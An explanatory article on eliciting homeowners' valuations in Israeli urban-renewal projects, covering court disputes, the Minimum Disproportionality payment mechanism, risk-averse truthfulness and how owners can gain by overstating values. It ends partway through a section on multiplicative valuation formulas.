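# Eliciting subjective valuations from people who gain by overstating them: indirect elicitation and risk-averse truthfulness

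## Owners who must value what they give up

Preference elicitation is the part of economics and game theory concerned with finding out how much people value things. Auctions need these values, and so do schemes for splitting rent among flatmates or compensating people for property they lose, but usually only the person concerned knows them. Direct elicitation means asking people to state the value of each item. Indirect elicitation means inferring it from other answers or choices, such as what someone pays to keep the item. The difference matters most when compensation rises with the stated value, because people can then collect more by exaggerating.

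Under one Israeli urban renewal programme, for example, called pinui-binui (roughly "evacuate and build"), a developer persuades the owners of an ageing block to move out temporarily, then demolishes it and builds a bigger one. The owners pay nothing and each gets a new apartment, while the developer earns its money by selling the additional ones. *Why a recent Israeli court ruling on urban renewal is less alarming*, a 2026 opinion article from JNS, attributes the urgency of renewal to the age of the buildings, many of which predate modern earthquake standards and would withstand missiles poorly. Klein Elmalem, Gonen and Segal-Halevi (2025), who treat the problem mathematically in *Fairness In Real Estate Division*, note that at least two-thirds of a building's owners must agree. A few owners can therefore hold up the rest by refusing to sign, often because they think a neighbour has a better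 deal.

### What the courts compare

Klein Elmalem and colleagues describe a typical complaint, in which a homeowner's new apartment is 19 square metres larger than the old one, while neighbours who started with larger apartments gain 23. Courts often reject this complaint on the ground that owners of larger apartments belong to a different "class", so the two gains are not comparable. The Tel Aviv District Court reasoned similarly when it dismissed a small-flat owner's appeal. S. Horowitz's *TAMA 38*, a law firm's note named after Israel's scheme for strengthening or replacing buildings at risk from earthquakes, describes the court's test, which compares the floor area the flat gains with the area gained by flats with similar characteristics.

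Owners compare more than floor area. In another Tel Aviv dispute, summarised in the law firm Afik & Co.'s *In a TAMA 38 project, the principle of equality* (2026), two owners refused to sign because others were getting more. According to the translated decision, Afik & Co.'s *(Tel Aviv) 1728/22 Sheinman Nava v. Agmon Israela* (2026), the agreement promised everyone a new apartment two floors above the old one, but one apartment went up five. The owner of five units was to have a salt room, a sauna and wooden parquet at the developer's expense. The Supervisor of Real Estate Registration, who hears such cases, counted the additional floors and the fittings as excess benefits, but not the five-unit owner's architect, removal costs or rent during construction. The project could go ahead provided that the owners who had lost out were compensated.

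The most common way to avoid these quarrels is to give every owner the same number of additional square metres, and Israeli courts supported this for years. But in May 2026 the Tel Aviv District Court held that a uniform addition discriminates against the owners of large apartments. The case concerned a project in Ramat Gan where the old apartments ranged from about 35 to more than 100 square metres and the developer offered about 12 more to each. The court agreed to enforce the agreement against one owner who had refused to sign, but only if she received a balancing payment of 141,360 shekels. ציאון (2026) reported in *הקרב על התוספת האחידה*, on the news site ynet, that 35 of the project's 37 owners appealed to the Supreme Court in July. The owners who appealed argue that the state grants the additional building rights to get buildings strengthened, not to enrich the owners of the most valuable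 flats, and that the largest apartment would still be the largest after a uniform addition.

Equal percentage increases do not obviously work better. According to JNS, new apartments must have at least about 65 square metres, so the owner of a 40-square-metre apartment needs an increase of 63 per cent. The same percentage would turn a 100-square-metre apartment into one of more than 160, which would be financially viable in few projects. In August the Justice Ministry and the Urban Renewal Authority published an outline that would let developers offer owners differing compensation. People in the property trade responded that such a document cannot replace a legal ruling (מירובסקי, 2026, *מסמך התמורות בהתחדשות עירונית לא יכול להחליף הכרעה משפטית*).

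Anyone can check a flat's size and floor, but these are a poor guide to what its owner loses. Two owners with flats of the same size may value the same replacement quite differently if one cares about morning light and the other about being near the ground.

### Improvement, as each owner sees it

Klein Elmalem and colleagues start from the owners' own values instead. Each owner has a value for every old apartment and every new one, and judges the outcome by improvement:

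improvement = value of the new apartment − value of the old apartment + payment

The payment may be negative, in which case the owner pays. Owners also apply this formula to their neighbours, always using their own valuations. Someone who thinks the flat upstairs was worth little will conclude that its owner gained a lot from the project, whatever that owner thinks.

This can leave everyone aggrieved even when nobody lies. Suppose Ruth and Amir will receive identical new apartments. Ruth values her old flat 100,000 shekels above Amir's, and Amir values his 100,000 above hers. Ruth thinks Amir gave up less than she did for the same reward, so he gained 100,000 more than she did. Amir thinks the same about Ruth. If Ruth pays Amir 50,000, his complaint disappears and hers doubles to 200,000. The two complaints add up to 200,000 however much one pays the other. Klein Elmalem and colleagues prove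 that, around any closed circle of owners who each compare themselves with the next, payments redistribute the envy but leave its total unchanged.

To settle matters between Ruth and Amir, an outsider would have to know how much each prefers their own old home. Only Ruth and Amir know this, and both have a reason to overstate it.

### Agents, reports and mechanisms

In game theory, Ruth and Amir are agents, people who report valuations and care about the result. A report is whatever the agent states, true or not. If Ruth's flat is worth 2 million shekels to her and she writes down 2.5 million, her report is 2.5 million. A mechanism is a rule that turns everyone's reports into an outcome, such as "The highest bidder takes the painting and pays the bid." In the rebuilding case, the outcome is an assignment of new apartments and a payment to or from each owner.

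Klein Elmalem and colleagues assume quasilinear utility, which means that an agent's utility is the value of the item received plus the money received. An owner with this utility is as content with an apartment worth 3 million to her as with one worth 2.9 million and 100,000 in cash. Klein Elmalem and colleagues also require budget balance, so the payments among the agents must sum to zero. If one of three owners receives 40,000 and another receives 10,000, the third must pay 50,000. Any extra payment an owner gains by exaggerating therefore comes from the other owners.

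An owner's utility doesn't include her old apartment, because the developer demolishes it whatever she says. Subtracting its value shifts her improvement by a constant, so it doesn't change which outcome she prefers. The value matters to her only because the mechanism uses it to work out what she should get.

### Lies that pay and lies that are safe

A manipulation is a false report. To classify manipulations, let U(r, s) be an agent's utility, under her true values, when she reports r and the other agents report s, and let t be her true report. She knows r and t but generally not s.

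A false report r is a profitable manipulation if U(r, s) > U(t, s) for at least one set s of reports by the others, where t is the truthful report. A familiar example is voting for one's second choice to keep out a third, which helps when the first choice has no chance of winning. A mechanism is truthful if no agent ever has a profitable manipulation. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, so she cannot do better than bid her value.

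A manipulation r is safe if U(r, s) ≥ U(t, s) for every s. The tactical vote is not safe, because the voter might hold the deciding vote between her first and second choices. Shading a bid is safe in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids. A bidder who bids her full value gains nothing whether she wins or loses, so a slightly lower bid cannot leave her worse off, and she gains if it wins.

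A mechanism is risk-averse truthful, or RAT, if every lie that could benefit an agent could also leave that agent worse off than telling the truth. Bu, Song and Tao introduced the idea in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (2021), where "cake" stands for any divisible thing whose parts people value differently, such as land. They proved that no deterministic mechanism for dividing it can be truthful and also guarantee every agent a fair share by their own valuation, even with only two agents. They then asked what weaker property the old method of "I cut, you choose" has.

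Suppose the cutter likes all parts of the cake equally. If she is honest, she cuts it in the middle and gets half. If she knew that the chooser cared only for the leftmost fifth, she could cut there, let him take it and keep the other four-fifths. Without that knowledge, she might be left with only the fifth. Any dishonest cut could leave her with less than half, so the method is RAT, but it isn't truthful because such a cut can sometimes get her more.

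*It's Not All Black and White* (Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao, 2025) extends risk-averse truthfulness from cake-cutting to mechanisms of every kind. It also defines the RAT-degree, the number of other agents' reports a liar would have to know before a profitable lie became safe.

### The simplest safe overstatement

Hartman and colleagues also give the simplest example of a mechanism that fails the test. Each of several indivisible goods goes for free to the agent who reports the highest value for it. Reports cannot exceed some maximum, say 100. An agent's value for a bundle is the sum of her values for the goods in it. If agents tie for a good, a fixed rule picks the winner without regard to who got the other goods.

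Now take an agent who values a parking space at 30, and compare an honest report with a report of 100.

| Highest report among the others | She reports 30 | She reports 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | She wins | She wins |
| 60 | She loses | She wins |
| 100 | She loses | She ties and may win |

The lie does at least as well as the truth in every row. Winning is free, a higher report can only turn a loss into a win, and the goods do not affect one another. Reporting the maximum for every good therefore never leaves her worse off, and she gains whenever the best rival report for some good lies between her true value and the cap. The condition on ties matters because, if the tie-breaking rule favoured agents who had won little so far, winning a good she hardly wanted might make her lose one she did want.

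An agent can see all this without knowing anything about her rivals. If every agent sees it, they all report 100 for everything, no one can tell from the reports who wants what, and the tie-breaking rule determines who gets the goods.

The problem arises because agents risk nothing by overstating their values. Hartman and colleagues show that with three or more goods, the mechanism becomes RAT if each agent's reports are scaled to add up to the same total. To raise her reported value for one good, an agent must then lower it for another, and she may lose the second without winning the first.

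An owner's report on her old apartment resembles the unscaled version. Klein Elmalem and colleagues observe that, under the payment rule they study, reporting a higher value for the old apartment increases the payment an owner receives without changing who gets which new apartment. Lying about the new apartments is riskier. An owner who understates the value of the one she expects to get may also receive more money, but she may instead get a worse apartment.

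### Two meanings of risk aversion

Bu and colleagues call their property "risk-averse truthful", which can be confusing because economists already use "risk-averse" in a different sense. In the usual sense, a risk-averse agent assigns probabilities to outcomes and maximises expected utility, with a concave utility of money, so each additional shekel adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of money, an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth the same as 25 for certain. Such an agent dislikes gambles but will take one if the odds are good enough.

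The agent in the definition of RAT refuses every lie that could leave her worse off than telling the truth, however small or unlikely the loss. Suppose an owner believes that a certain lie has a 99% chance of gaining her 50,000 shekels and a 1% chance of costing her 1,000. An owner who is risk-averse in the economist's sense would tell the lie unless her aversion were extraordinary, but the agent in the definition would not.

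Concavity in the utility of money does not affect whether a mechanism is RAT. The definitions of safe and profitable depend only on which of two outcomes the agent prefers for each set of rival reports, and making utility concave in money does not change those preferences. RAT assumes an agent who does not know the other reports and will not bet on them. Bu and colleagues deliberately left out probabilities because they saw no natural way to assign them to other people's possible valuations.

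A lie that never hurts the liar and sometimes helps appeals to both an expected-utility maximiser and an agent who avoids all risk, so a mechanism that is not risk-averse truthful (RAT) is vulnerable to both. A RAT mechanism gives only the agent who avoids all risk a reason to be honest.

Bu and colleagues contrast their notion with an earlier one by Brams, Jones and Klamler, under which an agent lies only if the lie is certain to do better than the truth. The free-goods mechanism meets that earlier standard, since an agent who reports 100 for the parking space gains nothing when her rivals report 20. Under the weaker condition, an agent lies if the lie never does worse and sometimes does better. This covers her overstatement, which any sensible person would make.

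Hartman and colleagues changed "risk-averse" to "risk-avoiding", which has the same initials, because the agents in the definition avoid risk completely. The distinction is useful in their own paper, which also discusses auction revenue and there uses "risk-averse" in the economist's sense, for buyers whose caution makes a second-price auction earn less on average than a first-price one. Klein Elmalem and colleagues adopt "risk-avoiding" in their definition, though "Risk-Averse truthful" remains in one of their proofs.

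## Why direct questions fail

The rule that pays owners more for claiming more resembles an older rule for dividing inheritances, which goes back to the Polish mathematician Bronisław Knaster. The University of St Andrews' *Knaster* illustrates it with three children, Ann, Bob and Carol, who inherit a car and submit sealed bids of £9,000, £8,100 and £7,200. Ann bid the most and gets the car. Each child is due a third of their own bid, which is £3,000 for Ann, £2,700 for Bob and £2,400 for Carol. Ann puts the £6,000 by which her bid exceeds her share into a pot. Bob and Carol take their shares from the pot, and all three split the remaining £900 equally. Ann therefore pays £5,700, Bob receives £3,000 and Carol receives £2,700. By their own valuations, each has £300 more than a third of the car.

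This assumes that the children bid honestly. Suppose instead that Bob, who values the car at £8,100, bids £8,550. Ann still gets the car, and Bob receives £3,100 instead of the £3,000 he would have received by bidding honestly. But if he bids £9,450, he wins the car and pays £6,000 for it, so he gains only £2,100. Bob doesn't know Ann's bid, so any exaggeration might win him the car when he would have been better off with the money.

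An owner who exaggerates the value of her old apartment can't win it by mistake, because the developer is going to demolish it.

### Each owner's fair share

Klein Elmalem, Gonen and Segal-Halevi (2026) call their rule the Minimum Disproportionality mechanism in *Fair Allocation of Improvements*, the revised version of their paper on rebuilding. It gives each owner one new apartment and a payment. If the old apartments were all worthless and the new ones were replaced by a car and two worthless parking bays, the payments would match Knaster's.

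In their example, owner 1 lives in old apartment o1 and owner 2 in old apartment o2. They value these and the new apartments, a1 and a2, as follows, in unspecified units.

| | o1 | o2 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 | 160 | 210 | 250 | 290 |
| Owner 2 | 175 | 275 | 350 | 325 |

Klein Elmalem and colleagues don't work out the payments for this example, but they follow from the formula.

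First, each owner's valuations determine a total improvement, which is the value of all the new apartments minus the value of all the old ones. Owner 1 values the new apartments at 540 together and the old ones at 370, so her total is 170. The total doesn't depend on who gets which apartment, or on payments, since they sum to zero. With n owners, an owner's fair share is 1/n of that owner's total, so Owner 1's fair share is 85. Owner 2's total is 225, so his fair share is 112.5.

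An owner's disproportionality is the amount by which she falls short of her fair share:

DP_i = fair share of owner i − improvement of owner i

A negative number means that she gets more than her fair share.

Next, the mechanism assigns the new apartments to maximize the total value the owners place on what they get. Giving a2 to owner 1 and a1 to owner 2 yields 290 + 350 = 640, while the reverse yields 250 + 325 = 575. So owner 1 gets a2.

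Finally, the payment to each owner is

p_i = DP_i − DP_N/n

where DP_i is the owner's disproportionality before any payments and DP_N is the sum of these figures over all owners. An owner who falls short by more than the average receives money, and one who falls short by less pays.

| | Owner 1 | Owner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair share | 85 | 112.5 |
| Improvement before payments | 130 | 75 |
| Disproportionality before payments | −45 | 37.5 |
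| Payment | −41.25 | 41.25 |
| Improvement after payments | 88.75 | 116.25 |

Owner 1 pays owner 2 41.25, and each ends up 3.75 above their fair share.

### Why this is the best available outcome

Klein Elmalem and colleagues prove that no other combination of assignment and balanced payments would make the largest disproportionality smaller. The proof has two parts, one for the payments and one for the assignment.

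When one owner pays another a shekel, the payer's disproportionality rises by one and the recipient's falls by one, so payments never change the total across owners, DP_N. The largest individual disproportionality can't be below the average, DP_N/n, and the payment formula brings every owner to exactly that average.

The last step is to find the assignment with the lowest DP_N, which is the sum of the fair shares minus the sum of the improvements. The fair shares are the same for every assignment, and each owner gives up the same old home under every assignment, so DP_N varies only with the values owners place on their new apartments. It is lowest when the total of these values is highest. In the example, the reverse assignment has a total value 65 lower, so DP_N would be 57.5 instead of −7.5, and each owner would end up 28.75 short of their fair share.

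The proof also shows why an owner's reports about the old apartments have no effect on who gets which new one.

### When nobody can have a fair share

An outcome is proportional if every owner gets at least her fair share. Such an outcome can exist only if the average DP_N/n is zero or less, so the mechanism also shows whether one exists.

Sometimes the formula prescribes no payments. For example, Ruth and Amir each value their own old flat 100,000 shekels above the other's, and they will receive identical new ones. Each starts 50,000 shekels short of a fair share, which is also the average shortfall, so neither pays the other.

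An outcome is envy-free if no owner thinks anyone else improved more than she did. Envy-free outcomes are always proportional, because an owner who envies nobody must have at least the average improvement. So if no proportional outcome exists, no envy-free one does either. With three or more owners, an outcome can be proportional without being envy-free, since an owner may get more than the average improvement and still think one neighbour did better.

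Klein Elmalem and colleagues also want to minimise the largest envy. They can quickly calculate the payments that do this for any given assignment, but they know of no fast way to find the best assignment, so their analysis of lying focuses on disproportionality.

Ruth and Amir disagree about what the old flats are worth. Klein Elmalem and colleagues prove that if all owners use the same values for the old flats, such as market prices, payments can always make the value-maximising assignment envy-free. If Ruth and Amir both accepted an appraiser's view that her flat was worth 100,000 more than his, Amir could pay Ruth 50,000 and neither would envy the other.

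Using an appraiser's figures would also leave the owners with nothing to exaggerate about their old homes, but they may not accept those figures as a measure of their loss. The homeowner who complained in court that others had gained more floor area also complained that her new flat lacked two advantages of her old one, a square shape and no adjacent neighbours.

### What an overstatement earns

Suppose an owner overstates the value of her old apartment by d and the other reports stay the same. This affects the calculation in three ways.

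Her total improvement falls by d, so her fair share falls by d/n, while the improvement she appears to get falls by d. Her disproportionality therefore rises by d − d/n = d(n − 1)/n.

The sum DP_N rises by the same amount, so the average rises by d(n − 1)/n².

Her payment, which is her own disproportionality minus the average, rises by the difference:

gain = d(n − 1)/n − d(n − 1)/n² = d((n − 1)/n)²

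Every other owner's disproportionality is unchanged, but the formula subtracts a higher average, so each of them loses d(n − 1)/n². These losses add up to the liar's gain. An appendix proof by Klein Elmalem and colleagues implies a larger gain, d(n − 1)/n, because it has a factor of n where n − 1 is correct. The error doesn't affect their conclusion that the lie is safe and profitable.

In the two-owner example, each unit of overstatement earns owner 1 a quarter of a unit.

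| Owner 1's claim for o1 | Payment | Owner 1's true improvement | Owner 2's true improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 (the truth) | Owner 1 pays 41.25 | 88.75 | 116.25 |
| 260 | Owner 1 pays 16.25 | 113.75 | 91.25 |
| 325 | None | 130 | 75 |
| 725 | Owner 1 receives 100 | 230 | −25 |

Owner 1's lie doesn't waste anything, since each new apartment still goes to the owner who values it more and the two owners' improvements always add up to 205. But it takes money from owner 2. When owner 1 claims 260, owner 2 gets 21.25 less than his fair share. When she claims 725, he would have been better off without the project.

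The lie also hides that a fair outcome was available. If the mechanism's operator uses the claim of 260, both owners appear to be 21.25 short of their fair shares, so the operator will conclude that no proportional outcome exists. With honest reports, both would have been above their fair shares.

The incentive to overstate is stronger in larger buildings. In a building with ten owners, an owner gains 81 per cent of the amount by which she overstates her valuation, and with 37 owners, as in the Ramat Gan project, she gains almost 95 per cent. If she overstates by 100,000 shekels there, she gains about 94,700 and each neighbour loses only about 2,600, which they might never notice.

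### Running down the neighbours' apartments

Limiting what owners may claim for their own old homes would not be enough, because the mechanism also uses each owner's valuation of her neighbours' old apartments. If she understates the value of one of these by d, the total improvement calculated from her valuations rises by d and her fair share rises by d/n. She then appears to be further below her fair share, so the payment she receives rises by d(n − 1)/n².

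This gain is small when there are many owners, but she can do the same to every neighbour. If she understates each of the other n − 1 apartments by d, she gains d((n − 1)/n)², the same as if she had added d to her own. In the two-owner example, owner 1 could truthfully report 160 for her own apartment and report 110 instead of 210 for owner 2's. She would again pay 16.25 instead of 41.25.

The payment formula explains why the two lies are equivalent. The part that depends on an owner's reports about old apartments is

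((n − 1)/n)² × (her own old apartment − the average of the others' old apartments)

Her payment depends only on the gap between the values she reports for her own apartment and for her neighbours', so it doesn't change if she adds the same amount to every old apartment in the building, including her own. She can widen the gap by overstating the value of her own apartment or by understating the value of her neighbours', though not below zero.

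### Why lies about the new apartments are riskier

The new apartments enter the formula similarly, but with the opposite sign. In the example, owner 1 values a2 at 290. If she reports 230 instead, she still gets a2 and pays 26.25 instead of 41.25.

If she reports 210, however, giving her a2 appears to yield 210 + 350 = 560, while giving her a1 yields 250 + 325 = 575. The assignment therefore changes, and she gets a1, which is worth 250 to her. She pays 53.75, leaving her with 196.25, compared with 248.75 if she had told the truth.

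The assignment changes when her report for a2 falls below 225. She can't work out this threshold herself, because it depends on how much more owner 2 values a1 than a2. Her lie is therefore profitable but not safe. Even without any old apartments, no deterministic mechanism with balanced payments can be fair and also rule out all such lies.

### When everyone overstates

Now suppose that all the owners exaggerate the value of their own old homes, by different amounts. Compared with honest reporting, an owner's payment changes by

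(n − 1)/n × (her overstatement − the average overstatement)

where the average includes her own. So an owner gains only by exaggerating more than her neighbours do on average.

If everyone overstates by the same amount, the payments are the same as if everyone had been honest. In the example, if owner 1 claims 260 for o1 and owner 2 claims 375 for o2, owner 1 still pays 41.25. But neither owner has a reason to go back to the truth. If only owner 1 were honest, she would pay 25 more.

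Owners also have no natural point at which to stop exaggerating. In Klein Elmalem and colleagues' model, a valuation can be any non-negative number, so without a cap there is no best report, because a higher one always earns more. They describe reporting the maximum possible value as a dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as any other whatever the other owners report, but this requires a maximum to exist.

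With a cap, the owners all report the maximum, as the agents in the free-goods mechanism do, so their reports are just as uninformative. Suppose three owners value their old homes at 2 million, 2.4 million and 3.1 million shekels, and nobody may claim more than 5 million. If they all claim 5 million, they overstate by 3 million, 2.6 million and 1.9 million, an average of 2.5 million. Compared with honest reporting, the payments change as follows.

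| True value of old home | Overstatement | Change in payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | 3,000,000 | +333,333 |
| 2,400,000 | 2,600,000 | +66,667 |
| 3,100,000 | 1,900,000 | −400,000 |

The owner who gives up the most valuable home loses the most, because she has the least room to exaggerate. A cap of 10 million would have the same effect, since it would add 5 million to each overstatement and to the average. The payments are the same as if nobody had asked the owners about their own homes.

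### Two owners whom no truthful mechanism can tell apart

A better payment formula would not solve this. Klein Elmalem and colleagues don't make the general argument, but it follows in a few steps from the definition of a truthful mechanism.

Suppose an old apartment belongs to either Dana or Noa, and nobody else knows which. They would value every new apartment identically and differ only in how much they value the old one, which is worth 3 million shekels to Dana and 2 million to Noa. Since neither can keep the old apartment, they rank every combination of new apartment and money the same way.

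With the neighbours' reports held fixed, an honest Dana and an honest Noa might get different outcomes. If the mechanism is truthful, Dana can't prefer Noa's outcome to her own, because then she would pretend to be Noa. Noa can't prefer Dana's outcome, for the same reason. Since they rank outcomes in the same way, both must regard the two outcomes as equally good.

Dana therefore gets nothing for the extra million shekels she lost. Her improvement is a million shekels smaller than Noa's would have been, and no truthful mechanism that allocates only new apartments and money can make up any of the difference.

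Nisan proves in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that in a truthful mechanism, once the other reports are fixed, an agent's payment depends only on which alternative the mechanism chooses. Here the alternatives are the ways of assigning the new apartments. If two reports led to the same assignment but different payments, an agent whose honest report brought the worse payment would give the other one. The Minimum Disproportionality mechanism violates this condition because reporting a higher value for the old apartment changes the payment but not the assignment.

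Replacing the question with a more elaborate procedure, such as several rounds of offers, doesn't solve the problem. Nisan also proves the revelation principle: if every agent in a procedure has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, then there is a truthful mechanism, in which agents report their valuations directly, that leads to the same outcomes and payments. No truthful mechanism can compensate Dana for her additional loss, so no such procedure can either.

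Bergemann, Morris and Takahashi (2017), in *Interdependent preferences and strategic distinguishability*, reach a related conclusion under more general assumptions, which allow one person's preferences to depend on another's. They show that a mechanism can guarantee that two types of agent behave differently only if the types differ in their preferences or in how those preferences relate to other people's. If Dana and Noa are alike in both respects, no mechanism can guarantee that they will act differently.

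The argument is weaker if a mechanism only has to be risk-averse truthful (RAT), but it still rules out the most obvious kind of compensation, which is simply paying people more when they say they have lost more. If a mechanism never leaves Dana with a worse outcome than Noa would have had, and sometimes leaves her with a better one, then Noa can lie safely and profitably by claiming to be Dana. So a RAT mechanism can pay Dana more in some cases only if it treats her worse in others.

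### What would make the answer matter

The argument depends on owners caring only about their own new apartment and money. Some probably also care about what their neighbours get. Dana thinks she has fallen further behind the neighbours than Noa would in her place, and she might be willing to give up more money to see them get less. The two would then rank whole allocations differently, and a mechanism might be able to tell them apart. Owners' refusals to sign when a neighbour seems to get a better deal suggest that such feelings are common, but Klein Elmalem and colleagues leave them out of the utility formula.

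Before the demolition, Dana and Noa would also make different choices. Suppose each can either stay in her home or accept a final offer of a new apartment and money, worth 2.5 million in total to either of them. Noa accepts and Dana refuses. Noa could pretend to be Dana by refusing, but she would lose half a million. Her choice is informative because she could keep her old home. Once enough neighbours have signed, though, a court may enforce the project against an owner who refuses, and then that owner can't keep her home.

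So a mechanism can discourage a false number only if the number affects something the person still cares about. Bob's bid for the car does, because he may have to buy it. A retailer's order from a supplier with limited stock does too. She has to take the goods, so an inflated order can be made to count against her. *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, by Lariviere and Cachon, analyses this case. Under many rules for sharing out the stock, retailers try to get a larger allocation by ordering more than they need. Under others they order exactly what they need, although no rule of this kind maximises the retailers' total profits.

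An owner can overstate the value of her demolished home without risking a new apartment she likes less. Klein Elmalem and colleagues therefore propose asking her about features, such as a balcony or a high floor, that some of the new apartments may also have. If she exaggerates the value of the balcony she is losing, she may be given an apartment with a balcony when she would have preferred a different one.

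## Asking about characteristics instead of apartments

Klein Elmalem and colleagues propose a form that asks an owner what characteristics such as parking, natural light and a high floor are worth to her, instead of asking her to price whole apartments. The mechanism's operator records which characteristics each old and new apartment has, and a formula combines these records with her answers to compute her value for every apartment. The idea comes from property appraisers, who value apartments in much the same way. The Minimum Disproportionality mechanism then uses the computed values as if the owner had stated them.

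She can therefore overstate the value of her old home only by overstating the value of one of its characteristics, which also raises the calculated value of any new apartment with that characteristic.

### Two formulas

The simpler formula is additive. An apartment's value to an owner is the sum of the values she gives to the characteristics it has:

v_i(a) = sum of α_(i,t) over every characteristic t that apartment a has

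where α_(i,t) is owner i's value for characteristic t. The valuations in the two-owner example come from this formula and the following reports.

| Characteristic | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Old apartments with it | New apartments with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good airflow | 100 | 75 | o1, o2 | a2 |
| Natural light | 50 | 100 | o2 | a1, a2 |
| Parking | 140 | 150 | none | a1, a2 |
| High floor (above the fifth) | 60 | 100 | o1, o2 | a1 |

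Owner 1's old home has good airflow and is on a high floor, so its value to her is 100 + 60 = 160. Apartment a2 has good airflow, light and parking, so its value to her is 290.

The other formula is multiplicative. Each apartment has a base price, which is its size multiplied by the local market price per square metre. The owner says by what percentage each characteristic raises or lowers that price:

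v_i(a) = base price of a × product of ρ_(i,t) over every characteristic t that a has

Here ρ_(i,t) is 1.06 if she adds 6 per cent for a characteristic and 0.9 if she takes off 10 per cent, as someone who dislikes heights might for a high floor. In Klein Elmalem and colleagues' example, an apartment has a base price of 210 and an owner adds 3 per cent for light, 7 for parking and 6 for height, so she values it at 210 × 1.03 × 1.07 × 1.06, or about 245.3.

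A balcony adds the same amount to every apartment under the additive formula, but adds more to an expensive apartment under the multiplicative one. The multiplicative formula is closer to what appraisers use in rebuilding projects. It also concedes something to appraisers, because with a base price taken from the market, owners disagree only about the adjustments. *Fair Division of the Replacement-Units Without an Appraiser in Urban Renewal Processes*, a project description by Gonan, Segal-Halevy and Klein (the same three researchers, with their names spelled differently), starts from the assumption that people's own values need not match an appraiser's estimates.

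### Exaggerating the value of a high floor

Suppose owner 1 claims more for her high floor, reporting 120 instead of 60. Her computed values for o1, o2 and a1 all rise by 60, to 220, 270 and 310, while a2 stays at 290. Giving her a2 and owner 2 a1 yields a total of 290 + 350 = 640, and the reverse yields 310 + 325 = 635, so she still gets a2.

Her total improvement on paper is now 310 + 290 − 220 − 270 = 110, and her fair share is 55. Her improvement before payments is 290 − 220 = 70, so her disproportionality is −15. Owner 2's is still 37.5, so the average is 11.25. She therefore pays 15 + 11.25 = 26.25, 15 less than if she had been honest.

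At 126, the reverse assignment totals 316 + 325 = 641, more than the other assignment's 640, so owner 1 gets a1. Based on the reported values, her fair share is 52 and her improvement is 316 − 226 = 90, so her disproportionality is 52 − 90 = −38. Owner 2 gets the apartment he likes less, and his disproportionality is 62.5. The average is 12.25, so owner 1 pays 12.25 + 38 = 50.25 for an apartment that is really worth 250 to her.

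| Owner 1's claim for a high floor | She gets | She pays | True value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (the truth) | a2 | 41.25 | 248.75 |
| 120 | a2 | 26.25 | 263.75 |
| 126 | a1 | 50.25 | 199.75 |

So the smaller lie gains her 15 and the slightly larger one costs her 49.

She gains 15 because her claim raises her stated value for a1, which owner 2 gets, so she appears to have been more generous to him than she was. The claim also raises her stated values for the two old apartments, but both are on high floors, so it raises them equally and the effects on her payment cancel out.

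The loss of 49 has two parts. The new assignment is worth 65 less in total than the one under honest reports, and because the mechanism equalises disproportionality, each owner bears half of that, 32.5. Owner 1 also now holds the apartment whose value she inflated by 66, and she pays a quarter of that inflation, 16.5.

She can't find the safe limit of 125 without knowing what owner 2 reports. If he had valued a high floor at 40 instead of 100, the assignment would have flipped once she overstated by more than 5.

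But owner 1 can tell another lie without risk. Both new apartments and owner 2's old home have natural light, but owner 1's old home doesn't. If she reports that light is worth nothing to her instead of 50, her reported values for both new apartments fall by 50, so the assignment can't change, whatever owner 2 reports. Her reported value for owner 2's old home also falls by 50, so she seems to have given up more by comparison and pays 28.75 instead of 41.25. Klein Elmalem and colleagues use the example only to illustrate the formula and don't discuss this lie. So the mechanism is not risk-averse truthful (RAT) when owners know the plans, even in the paper's own example.

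### Gardens that nobody will have and balconies that everybody will

Natural light can't serve as a check on owner 1 because it doesn't distinguish one new apartment from another. Klein Elmalem and colleagues prove that the mechanism has a safe and profitable manipulation in two such situations.

An owner can gain by overstating the value of a characteristic that no other apartment has, old or new. Suppose only her old home has a garden. The value she claims for it doesn't affect who gets which new apartment, but the payment she receives rises with her claim under both formulas. Under the additive formula, she gains as much as she would by overstating the value of her old home directly.

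The argument about Dana and Noa applies here too. If they differ only in how much they value the garden, which neither will have again, Noa can give Dana's answer and collect whatever the mechanism would pay Dana for her greater loss.

The other situation arises under the additive formula when an owner has the only balcony in the old building and every new apartment will have one. If she overstates the balcony's value by 100,000, her reported values for all the new apartments rise by 100,000 and the assignment stays the same. The value of her old home also rises by 100,000, while her neighbours' old homes gain nothing, so her payment rises. Dana, who cares more about balconies than Noa does, would be happier than Noa with any new apartment, but by the same amount for each one. That doesn't affect which combination of apartment and money Dana would choose, so her choices again don't distinguish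 her from Noa.

The proofs cover an owner who is alone in having the characteristic, but owners can also gain by misreporting when several of them have it. Suppose that four of ten old flats have a balcony and all the new ones will. Under the additive formula, each of the four owners with a balcony gains 54 shekels for every 100 she adds to her reported value of a balcony. Each of the other six gains 36 shekels for every 100 he subtracts from his, as long as the reported value doesn't go below zero.

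New buildings often give everyone the same features in this way. Buy It In Israel's *Urban Renewal in Israel*, a page on a property portal, describes a project in Giv'atayim in which four towers replaced seven blocks with 126 flats. Every original owner received a 4.5-room apartment on the tenth floor or higher, with a balcony and two covered parking spaces. If these owners had filled in a form that used an additive formula, their answers about balconies, parking and high floors could not have affected who got which apartment. An owner whose old flat had a balcony, when a neighbour's did not, could therefore have named any price for the balcony without affecting the allocation.

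An owner can also lie about several characteristics at once. Suppose that all the high apartments in the new building have a view and none of the low ones do. An owner whose old flat was high up but faced a wall could overstate the value of a high floor by 50,000 and understate the value of a view by 50,000. The two changes cancel out in every new apartment but raise the computed value of her old home by 50,000. Her payment then rises at no risk, unless her neighbours' old flats gain as much on average. In general, under the additive formula, a lie is safe if it changes the computed value of every new apartment by the same amount and does not lower her old home's value relative to the neighbours' average. Such a lie increases her payment if it raises her old home's value relative to that average.

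How much can be checked with the form therefore depends on how varied the new building is. With two new apartments, it is possible to learn only how much more an owner values one than the other, which in the example is how much owner 1 prefers good airflow to a high floor. Her other answers don't affect which apartment she gets, though the one about natural light affects her payment.

### When the balcony multiplies

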